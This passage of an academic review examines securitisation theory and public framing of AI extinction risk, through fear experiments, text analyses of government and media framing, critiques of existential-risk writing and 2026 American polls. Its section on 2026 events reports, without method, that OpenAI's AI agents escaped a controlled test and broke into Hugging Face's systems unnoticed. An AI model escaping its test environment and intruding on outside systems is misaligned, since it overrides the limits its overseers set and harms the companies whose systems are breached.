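McGillen's (2021) doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies*, shows how researchers can test securitisation theory, which none of the studies above set out to do. He begins with a televised speech in which President Trump described the situation at the Mexican border as a security crisis and asked for money to build a barrier. In a 2019 poll, 51% of Americans agreed that there was an escalating security crisis, and 49% thought that politicians had mainly manufactured it. McGillen wanted to know why the same attempt to present something as a threat convinces some people but not others.

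He measured what he calls securitisation attitudes: how serious people think a threat is after hearing such a claim, and how far they support a security response. Measuring these attitudes directly avoids the circular reasoning that critics say the theory relies on.

McGillen ran four experiments on how fear affects these attitudes. He tracked how people's fear rose and fell over time and compared conditions of high and low "efficacy". In research on frightening messages, efficacy usually means how strongly people believe that a response will work and that they can carry it out.

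Claims that first aroused fear and then reduced it were the most effective. When a claim frightened people without calming them enough afterwards, they reacted more defensively, which contributed to lower acceptance of the threat and less support for a response. Defensive reactions include dismissing the message or feeling that the speaker is trying to manipulate them. A warning that AI could kill everyone, with no believable account of how to prevent it, might provoke the same reactions.

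Existential fear, which comes from being reminded of one's own death, did not affect people's attitudes, though McGillen had also expected it to. This is another reason to doubt that fear of death explains why extinction messages are weak. However, McGillen measured whether people accepted a security claim, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to choose between messages.

If his findings hold for AI, they would help to explain why some warnings about it work better than others. The 2023 statement on extinction named a terrifying outcome but proposed no particular remedy, so on this account it gave readers little to reduce their fear. A campaigner who described the same danger and then proposed a credible system of inspections might win more support. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show whether this is true, because their headlines varied the kind of danger and not the remedy.

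Their experiments can't show how much the speaker matters either, because all the headlines imitated the same newspaper. The Harvard event has a similar limit because it had one main speaker. The closest evidence comes from the adversarial collaboration, in which each group said it would respond to its own kind of expert, but the groups were predicting their reactions to imagined news.

One experiment could test the effects of the speaker and the remedy together. Researchers would give four groups the same description of a danger from AI. Two groups would read that it came from an independent scientist, and two that it came from the head of an AI company. One group in each pair would also read about a plan for inspections. If the plan raised support equally for both speakers, McGillen's account of fear would be enough to explain the result. If it helped the scientist but made the executive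 look self-interested, researchers would also need to explain why people trust one and not the other.

Even this design would measure individual opinions, not the shared acceptance that securitisation theory is about. Researchers could get closer to measuring shared acceptance by having some participants discuss the warning in small groups before they answer, and comparing them with participants who read it alone.

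## What texts by governments, scientists and the media show

Surveys and experiments measure what audiences think about AI. Researchers study speeches, laws, public statements and news reports to learn what governments, scientists and the media have been telling those audiences.

Some researchers read a few texts closely. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three founding texts, one each from people who warn of extinction, people who want faster AI development, and critical scholars. Close reading brings out each argument in detail, but three texts can't show how common the arguments are. Other researchers label passages in a larger set of texts with codes, then count how often each code appears and which codes appear together. Software can do the counting for very large collections. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of AI coverage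 in the *New York Times*, which found both growing concern about losing control of AI and hope for benefits such as better healthcare. Regular readers would have seen both messages, but we can't learn from the articles which one they believed.

Securitisation requires an audience to accept that something is a threat, so a text can show only the attempt to persuade them. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) states this rule clearly but then counts American visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a successful case. It infers acceptance from the policy, which critics of the theory call circular.

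Texts are slightly better evidence that an audience accepted a message when a member of that audience later repeats it. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). The warning had clearly reached someone who could propose laws. But politicians repeat warnings for many reasons, and what they say may differ from what they do. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of 35 statements by African governments and the African Union, includes the same caution about its own material. In California, the Center helped to draft a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers test their models for catastrophic harms. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor, one of its most important audiences, vetoed it. A researcher who read only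 the bill would miss that response.

### Threats and risks in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 "speech acts" from American government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and news outlets, mainly CNN and the *New York Times*. They drew codes from securitisation theory and added more after a first reading, for a total of 30. The table shows how often three of these codes appeared together with "risk" and with "threat". The percentages, calculated from their counts, are the share of all "risk" or "threat" codings that overlapped with the other code.

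| Other code | Together with "risk" | Together with "threat" |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 (13%) | 90 (23%) |
| Regulation | 66 (6%) | 7 (2%) |
| Militarisation | 27 (2%) | 11 (3%) |

When these speakers used the word "threat", they were almost twice as likely to mention "security" as when they used "risk". "Security" appeared with "risk" more often in total because they used "risk" three times as often (1,135 times against 383). Regulation appeared more with "risk" than with "threat", both in total and per use, which supports the idea that risk framing leads to ordinary rules.

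The counts can't support much more than this. A long report contributes hundreds of codings and a one-sentence statement only a few, so one commission that writes at length can dominate the totals. Two codes also count as overlapping whether the writer affirms or denies a connection between them, so "AI is a threat to our security" and "AI is no threat to our security" would add the same amount to the table.

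Percentages within each document allow comparison between texts of different lengths. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation made up 20.3% of codings and militarisation 1.6%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation made up 3.3% and militarisation 10.7%. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that government texts divide into threat framing and risk framing.

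They attribute the division mainly to each body's purpose, since a security commission looks for enemies while a White House that has to coordinate many departments looks for rules. The president's party is a rival explanation, because most of the threat texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk texts from Biden's. Two cases in the article count against it. Trump's 2020 order on the government's own use of AI mostly used the language of risk. In 2024, with Biden in office, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). But these are only two cases, and the authors call the evidence on party inconclusive.

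The study also can't show how often the American government treats AI as a security issue, because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched for government documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. Only two of the 25 texts treated AI as ordinary politics, but a search of documents on farm or education policy might have found dozens that did.

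Scientific organisations mostly described a danger to all of humanity. The clearest examples are three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists held in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. In these statements, the scientists refer to "humanity" and to "catastrophic" risks. The study did not find "catastrophic" used in this way in domestic government documents. The scientists ask for safety research and international governance rather than emergency powers, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statements as risk framing on a global scale.

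The article classifies the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement as threat framing, but the statement mixes both framings, so another coder might disagree. The article reports no test of whether independent coders would sort the texts the same way. Readers have another reason to want such a test, because both authors work for an organisation that studies global catastrophic risks.

The study's evidence on the media is thinner. According to the study, even articles that reject the idea of an existential threat present the danger as one to humanity. In its main example, a writer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* asks policymakers to regulate the "real risks" of AI "and not fictional ones". The quoted sentence doesn't mention humanity, and the writer could have been thinking of individual victims of fraud or discrimination.

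### What "safety" means in three jurisdictions

Governments can use the same word but worry about different things. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) studied official texts that the European Union, the United States and China published between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Their software moved a window 15 words wide through the texts and recorded which words fell inside it together. It then built a network for each jurisdiction, with words as points and frequent pairings as links. To find the words most closely tied to "safety", they used a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

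score = ln [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain one word, p(y) the share that contain the other, and p(x, y) the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. In the EU texts, "health" appeared in 975 windows. The published figures imply that "safety" would have appeared in about 213 of these by chance, but it appeared in 715, which gives a score of 0.52.

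| Texts | Closest word to "safety" | Score | Windows with that word | Of these, windows that also contain "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.52 | 975 | 715 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.38 | 15 | 14 |
| China | Stability | 0.24 | 135 | 128 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China each regulate AI as a different kind of thing. The EU treats it as a product, like a medical device, that needs a certificate before anyone can sell it. The United States treats it as an engineered system that has to work reliably in each sector, and China treats it as a service that could disturb social order. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that no technical adjustment can overcome it.

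The evidence is much better for Europe than for the United States. In the American texts, the two words most closely associated with "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability", and each was found in only 15 windows. A 15-word window that moves one word at a time passes over each word 15 times, so each of the two almost certainly occurred once. The claim that American officials understand safety as an engineering property therefore rests largely on one mention of each word, close to "safety" and probably in the same list. "Harm" shared 147 windows with "safety", about ten times as many as "robustness" did, but scored lower because it was common throughout the texts. The finding that "education", "employment" and "finance" were among the best-connected words in the American network is better supported, and it fits a country where separate agencies regulate separate sectors.

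Translation complicates the Chinese comparison. The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese text about it will naturally cover more than an English text about safety alone. The types of document also differ. A product statute has to discuss health and certificates, while a diplomatic initiative doesn't, regardless of what their authors think AI is.

Even if the three governments picture AI differently, they may still be able to agree on narrow measures. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents both affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which did not require a shared definition of AI safety. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe an ideal that officials may not follow in practice. The texts can also lose their force quickly, as Biden's order did when Trump revoked it in January 2025.

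### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

People who expect the same technology can favor opposite policies if they disagree about what is under threat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee whose writing Field tested on some of his respondents, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in 2024 and has since founded an AI investment firm. The essay predicts that AI will soon exceed human abilities and that whoever controls it will gain a decisive military advantage.

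The scientists at the Beijing and Venice meetings also expected very powerful AI and asked for international cooperation. Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States must build it first, in a government-led project with wartime levels of secrecy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify his essay as national threat framing, with China as the main danger to the "free world". The essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Three of its seven uses of "existential" refer to a race with China, and only one clearly refers to AI as a danger to the human species.

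One argument against Aschenbrenner's essay builds on Nathan Sears's finding that great powers fail to protect humanity when they fear a rival more than the technology. If that pattern holds, the essay could help to start the race it describes, because officials who believe that losing means national destruction will not slow down to make a system safe. They may not slow down even with a comfortable lead, because they may not realise they have one. In the 1950s American officials believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union, but no such gap existed.

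The essay also rejects a pause in AI development with hardly any argument. It opposes a pause because of the contest with China, then says the contest must be won because a pause is impossible. Yet its forecast that superhuman AI will cost so much that only a government can pay for it gives some support to a pause, since governments could delay the technology by declining to pay.

Aschenbrenner expects advanced AI to defeat even nuclear deterrents, so a nuclear-armed rival that believed this might attack American data centres before the project was complete. The same fear could make an agreement attractive to both sides. Atomic negotiations in 1946 failed partly because one side already had the bomb, whereas no state yet has the kind of AI Aschenbrenner describes.

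His defenders answer, among other things, that if neither a treaty nor a pause is likely, the national security establishment may be the only part of government with the power and the motive to impose strict controls, especially under a president who distrusts other talk of AI safety. Critics reply that governments can require tests and better security through ordinary laws, without a secret national project. That is true, but it doesn't help much if legislators refuse to pass the laws.

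Aschenbrenner believes researchers can solve the technical problem of alignment, and that a lead of some months over China could give them enough time. If he is right, it makes some sense to race ahead to slow down later, but a short lead is nearly worthless if alignment takes decades. Much of the argument between the two sides therefore depends on a forecast about alignment research, which can't be drawn from the history of atomic diplomacy.

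Sears's argument also has a logical weakness. Sears defines macrosecuritisation failure as a failure to produce a response that keeps humanity safe, so using this definition to show that national framing is dangerous assumes part of the conclusion. The evidence has to come from the historical cases, where armies and economic interests may have contributed more to rivalry than anyone's choice of words did.

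A policy meant to protect one country can also protect the rest of the world. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a rule that makes AI companies guard their models against theft. A government might adopt it to stop China from copying American systems, but it would also keep those systems from terrorists. Similarly, the United States gave up its biological weapons programme partly to discourage its adversaries from acquiring such weapons, and other countries became safer too.

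Suppose two advisers both put the chance of losing control of superhuman AI at 10%, and both recommend strict security for the models. The first wants to protect humanity and recommends an international halt. The second wants to protect the United States and recommends doubling the budget. A survey that asked only about probabilities and security rules would miss their disagreement over the halt.

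### Do the warnings assume conscious machines?

Other critics think the warnings are overstated, whoever the audience is. Bareis and colleagues looked for unstated assumptions in academic writing on existential risk from AI. They searched two databases of peer-reviewed research in September 2024 and found 233 publications. They removed duplicates and off-topic papers, which left 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

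The reviewers report that many papers treat AI as a rival to humanity and judge its progress by games and tests. A considerable share link the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous, without showing how that could happen. Papers often calculate the probability or date of a catastrophe, which in the reviewers' opinion makes speculation look precise. Almost none discuss the chips, money, companies and politics that AI development depends on.

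The best reply to the point about consciousness is in the reviewed literature. The philosopher Leonard Dung writes that a dangerous system would need to surpass people in some strategically important abilities, such as planning, persuasion or hacking, and be fairly competent in many others. It wouldn't need to feel anything, just as a chess program beats people without wanting to win in any human sense. Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control (capability, tendency and access) don't include consciousness either. Bareis and colleagues cite nine papers as examples of definitions based on mental states or autonomy, but also cite four of them as examples of definitions based on what a system can do.

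People who give warnings can defend their use of probabilities by arguing that any policy depends on a judgement of likelihood, whether or not someone writes down a number. Bareis and colleagues make such a judgement themselves when they call these scenarios "wishful worries" that policymakers need not prioritise. Stating a figure such as 5% at least lets others see the disagreement and check the reasoning. But the critics are right that a number can look more reliable than it is, since the public's estimates change with the answer format.

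The complaint about missing material constraints is stronger. David Thorstad, a philosopher whose work is among the 81 papers, argues that hardware shortages and increasingly difficult research could stop AI from improving itself at an accelerating rate. This is a serious objection to any warning that depends on a sudden explosion of intelligence. It doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, and LEAP's median expert saw some risk of catastrophe even if progress is slow.

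Some of the most influential warnings do discuss material conditions at length. Aschenbrenner's essay covers chips, electricity and investment, but it fell outside Bareis and colleagues' search because it isn't peer-reviewed. They accept that their databases miss part of the field. Their findings are good evidence of weaknesses in the journal literature they read, but weaker evidence about the arguments that persuaded von der Leyen or the signatories of the 2023 statement.

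### Truth, sincerity and values

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that people who argue in good faith claim at once that what they say is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by norms their listeners can accept. Some critics have applied these three tests to warnings of extinction from AGI and concluded that the warnings fail all of them.

The critics argue that intelligence can't be reduced to physical processes in a brain, because it depends on having a body and sharing a life with other people. They conclude that programs that predict the next word don't understand anything, and that scaling them up won't produce a mind. People who warn of catastrophe can accept all of this, because a program that can find and exploit weaknesses in a power station's software could cause a blackout without understanding anything. To show that the danger is impossible, the critics would need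 to show that machines can't acquire dangerous abilities, and a theory of consciousness doesn't show that.

Critics judge whether warnings are sincere by looking at the speaker's motives. An AI executive who says the company's product might end the world also advertises how powerful it is, and may attract investors. OpenAI publicly called for regulation while lobbying to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. Such motives are a good reason to discount what executives say, but they apply much less to academics who have no product to sell. The critics also concede that they can't know what speakers believe and that some are probably sincere. A claim can be true even when the speaker profits from it.

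The test of rightness concerns values. The critics connect the warnings with longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, and say that it neglects people whom AI already harms. Many of these people live in poor countries and have had little say in AI policy. But concern about extinction doesn't require longtermism. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, in poor and rich countries alike.

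That answer addresses why extinction matters but not who should decide what to do about it. People in poor countries could face the same danger as everyone else and still object to rules that a few rich states and companies wrote without them.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the public's decision about how much risk to accept. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and let society's representatives set the limit.

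For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level that people accept in everyday life. Superforecasters' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe in the 2022 tournament imply about 75 deaths a year per million, just under that limit, while the experts' estimates imply about 525, more than five times the limit.

Starr distinguished the risk to each individual from the risk to society of an event with many deaths. A small chance of everyone dying at once can pose the same individual risk as a steady 75 deaths per million people each year, but a country could recover from the steady deaths and not from losing everyone. Even with the superforecasters' figure, someone has to decide whether to set a separate, stricter limit for disasters of that size.

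According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI developers have filled this gap with their own standards. In safety engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The strictest class of safety equipment may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies use the term for claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but they don't set a numerical limit, define catastrophe or specify a use. Khlaaf and Myers West also say that talk of existential risk and a race with China helps developers push unreliable systems into the armed forces.

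The last charge fits Aschenbrenner better than it fits the scientists who signed the Beijing statement. In the texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded, "catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and never with "militarisation", so people who discuss catastrophe and people who discuss armed forces seem largely to be making different arguments. Many who warn of extinction agree that companies shouldn't set their own limits. The Center for AI Safety, for example, helped write SB 1047, a bill that would have created a public oversight board.

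Supporters of broad tests for dangerous abilities also reply that a general-purpose model has no fixed job, and that users will find uses its developers never considered. A railway signal has one job, so an engineer can list the ways it might fail. If a general-purpose model can help someone design a pathogen, that ability matters in every product built on it, and testing one product at a time could miss the danger. This justifies testing for abilities in addition to using the older methods, but it doesn't justify letting the developer choose the pass mark.

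## Public opinion and political response in 2026

The debate over who should set limits on AI reached a much larger audience in the second half of 2026, when AI agents attacked a company, staff at a leading laboratory said AI could kill everyone, and Americans voted in midterm elections. Pollsters ran at least seven national polls on AI between mid-September and late October, so we know a fair amount about what Americans thought while politicians were deciding how to respond.

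### The attack and the warnings

In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, they had escaped a controlled test, and neither company knew at first.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company didn't yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay by SmarterArticles, collects these statements. Hubinger's estimate is high even for an expert. LEAP's median expert, who answered before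 the attack, gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, even if AI progressed rapidly.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on developers to slow the rate at which AI gains new abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

Social amplification theory would predict widespread alarm, because the attack suggested that developers didn't understand their own systems and an employee had resigned on grounds of conscience. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans also said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

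### Polls that range from 33% to 73%

Polls over about six weeks put the share of Americans who feared the gravest dangers from AI anywhere from 33% to 73%. The lowest figure comes from a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and the highest from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll for Politico, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* presents the network's own poll. Two foreign news reports, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*, give the sample sizes for the ABC and Quinnipiac polls.

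| Poll | Date | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | 1,770 | 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity |
| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people |
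| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post | October | More than 2,500 | 33% saw a high risk of human extinction |

Much of the range comes from how strongly people had to feel to be counted in each result. A person who is "somewhat concerned" that future AI could threaten human survival may still think such a threat very unlikely, and would probably not call the risk high.

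If we count only the stronger answers, the three polls gave similar results. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned. In Politico's, 37% called the risk significant or thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, and in ABC's, 33% saw a high risk. The similarity is partly luck, since "significant" and "high" may not mean the same thing. But the results suggest that roughly a third of Americans were seriously alarmed about extinction, and that another quarter to a third were mildly worried.

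The answers of the 17% in Politico's poll who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity are harder to interpret. The question was about whether this would happen "eventually", as The Express Tribune puts it, so some respondents might have been thinking of a date centuries away. Others may have chosen the strongest answer to show how much they disliked AI.

### Whether the warnings changed opinion

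Politico's 63% is ten points higher than YouGov's figure from eleven months earlier, but the difference in the questions' wording could account for the whole gap. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% might call that a moderate risk but wouldn't call the catastrophe likely. SmarterArticles concludes instead that belief in the danger "rose on cue" because of September's events.

Pollsters who repeated their own questions found much less change. In late September, 53% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. If the August and September polls each had a margin of error of three points, chance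 alone could produce a difference of about four points.

Opinion about the pace of AI development also seems to have been steady. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about two-thirds of Americans in February thought AI was advancing too fast. A poll published on 8 October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, put the figure at 64% (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The comparison is rough because nearly a fifth of February respondents said they weren't sure, while the October results leave almost no room for that answer.

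None of these repeated questions mentions extinction, so the answers could miss a rise in fear of it. A woman who finds her chatbot useful at work could hear Hubinger's estimate, start to fear for her children's lives, and still give Quinnipiac the same answer about AI in her daily life as she gave in March.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Liberals had clearly become more worried, but with only two polls three years apart, we can't tell how much of the change came before the attack on Hugging Face.

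The September warnings may have had little effect because so many people had already accepted the idea. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Securitisation theory predicts that after a break-in by AI agents, people should become more receptive to warnings about hacking than to warnings about extinction. In ABC's October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. This result fits the theory, but a single poll can't show a change, and people may well have ranked hacking above extinction before July too.

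### Democrats and Republicans change places

Pew Research Center has asked the same question about AI in daily life every year since 2021. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026 (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Pew finished its 2026 interviews before the attack on Hugging Face, so the series can't show any reaction to it.

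The overall share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed flat since 2023 because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats. Most of the movement came from liberal Democrats, among whom concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell by 14 points.

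Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI followed the same pattern. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in it. By February 2026, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. A Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026, so many people's answers probably depended as much on who was president as on the policy.

Kahan's theory of cultural cognition could explain the reversal. Trump has made rapid AI development a priority, so Republicans who worry about AI may now feel closer to Democrats than they would have in 2023. The timing fits the theory but can't prove it. The share of Democrats who expect AI to destroy jobs also rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, which could have made them more worried whoever was president.

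Democrats and Republicans are still much less divided over AI than over climate change. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. In both groups, 17% thought it almost certain, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). The gap was wider on other questions. In ABC's poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

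### Britain and Russia

In September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain after the same series of warnings. In Russia, the science magazine Naked Science and the pollster Russian Field surveyed 1,800 adults online between 3 and 6 November. The news site kp.ru reports that 59% thought fears of AI escaping human control were justified and 31% thought them exaggerated.

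Russians over 60 were the most worried, with 68% thinking the fears were justified, compared with 49% of those aged 18 to 29. In the United States, the young are now more negative than their elders. In ABC's poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The questions were different, and young Americans may have been thinking about jobs rather than loss of control.

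The American pattern is still a problem for the psychometric approach, which predicts that people fear a technology less as it becomes familiar. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older Americans to use ChatGPT. Yet among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%.

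### Believing speakers whom people distrust

Quinnipiac's September poll seems to contradict securitisation theory, which holds that a warning needs a speaker with standing. If that is right, AI company leaders whom the public distrusts should persuade hardly anyone. Asked how much they trusted these leaders, 45% of Americans answered "none at all" and 29% "not so much", or 74% in total. But 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, a fear that some of those leaders had voiced. At least 47% of Americans therefore had this concern and also distrusted the leaders.

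AI executives may not have needed to persuade anyone, because people had heard warnings about AI from other sources. Coxon had given up his job to speak out, which is a reason to take him more seriously than an executive. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, brought up the film *Terminator* when he discussed AI with the Associated Press. Almost a year before Amodei's essay, YouGov found that a majority feared the destruction of humanity.

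People can also believe a particular statement from someone they generally distrust. A tenant who distrusts his landlord will still leave the building if the landlord shouts that the boiler is about to explode, because the landlord has no obvious reason to make it up. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they are saying, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If the Politico and Quinnipiac samples both represent the country, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust AI leaders but consider their warnings sincere.

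Distrust may cause some of the fear. Slovic found that people judge a hazard partly by how much they trust those who manage it, and a powerful technology is more worrying when those people seem careless or greedy. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. When a chief executive admits that AI could be deadly, people who already distrust the industry take it as confirmation.

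More detailed results from the same polls could help separate these explanations. If distrust causes fear, the people who told Quinnipiac they had no trust in AI leaders should be the most concerned about human survival. If sincere warnings persuade people, the respondents who told Politico that the leaders meant what they said should see the greatest risk. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because people who already fear AI may find warnings about it more sincere.

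The result counts against any version of the theory that requires the audience to trust the speaker. But in the Copenhagen School's 1998 book, the speaker needs only a position that makes people take the claim seriously, and the head of an AI laboratory has inside knowledge whether or not people like him.

### The charge of distraction

Some experts thought the alarm was misplaced. Sandra Wachter, of the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Guardian in September that *Terminator* scenarios were a large distraction from real issues. Trump went further and called the warnings a hoax.

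Wachter could be right or wrong about the distraction whether the chance of extinction is 5% or zero, because her objection isn't about probability.

The autumn polls give little sign that worry about extinction distracted people from AI's other risks. In ABC's poll, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% that economic inequality would grow. Only 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

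Election campaigns are a better test of political attention, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments couldn't measure. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, lists job losses, electricity bills and children's safety as the AI issues that candidates from both parties campaigned on. Warnings about extinction clearly didn't push these issues out of the election. Candidates might have said more about these issues if Coxon and Hubinger had stayed silent, but nothing in the polls suggests it.

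### Slowing down or stopping

People's answers about what to do about AI depended heavily on the options pollsters offered. Politico asked whether AI was already "good enough" and development should pause, or whether development should continue because of the benefits. Respondents preferred a pause by 48% to 31%, and even Trump voters preferred it by 44% to 40%.

Quinnipiac's poll offered four options instead of two, and 47% of respondents chose to slow development down. Another 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Some of the 48% in Politico's poll would therefore probably have accepted a slower pace if the question had included that option.

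Regulation was more popular than a halt to AI development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

Between 30% and 48% of Americans supported a government order to stop work on powerful AI, which would be an exceptional measure. A large majority supported independent safety standards, a form of ordinary regulation that already applies to aircraft and medicines. In Politico's poll, at least 15% of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity but did not choose a pause.

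### The response in Washington

On 11 September a reporter asked Trump whether he had concerns about extinction. He said he had none, and that the country would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't "win AI".

Congress did little in September. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported on 14 September that some House Democrats had asked the Speaker to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. The House left anyway and wasn't due back until November. The next day, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined a forum in Washington that called for a much stronger response to AI.

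On 23 September Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. They had announced the bill on 3 September, before Coxon resigned, so it wasn't a response to his warning or Hubinger's. The bill is a much more complete securitising move than the 2023 statement on extinction because it proposes an exceptional measure, whereas the statement called only for the risk to be a priority.

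In June the White House ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework with the leading AI developers. On 29 September Trump met technology executives, who signed an accord that he described as a "constitution" for policing themselves. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor is a step towards the independent standards that most Americans wanted, but the accord is voluntary, so companies would not break the law by ignoring it.

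The accord also relies on the good faith of the executives whom 74% of Americans had just said they didn't trust. It does not seem to have satisfied the public. In ABC's October poll, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats still said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it, the same share as in the AP-NORC poll.

### Two threats and two audiences

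The president largely rejected the threat of an AI catastrophe, but officials as a whole were less dismissive. The public only partly accepted the threat.

Most Americans accepted that AI posed some danger to humanity, but fewer than half wanted development to stop. None of the polls measured what people thought other Americans believed, so they do not show the shared acceptance that the theory describes. News coverage of the polls may have created some of this shared acceptance by showing people who privately feared extinction that 63% of the country also saw a risk.

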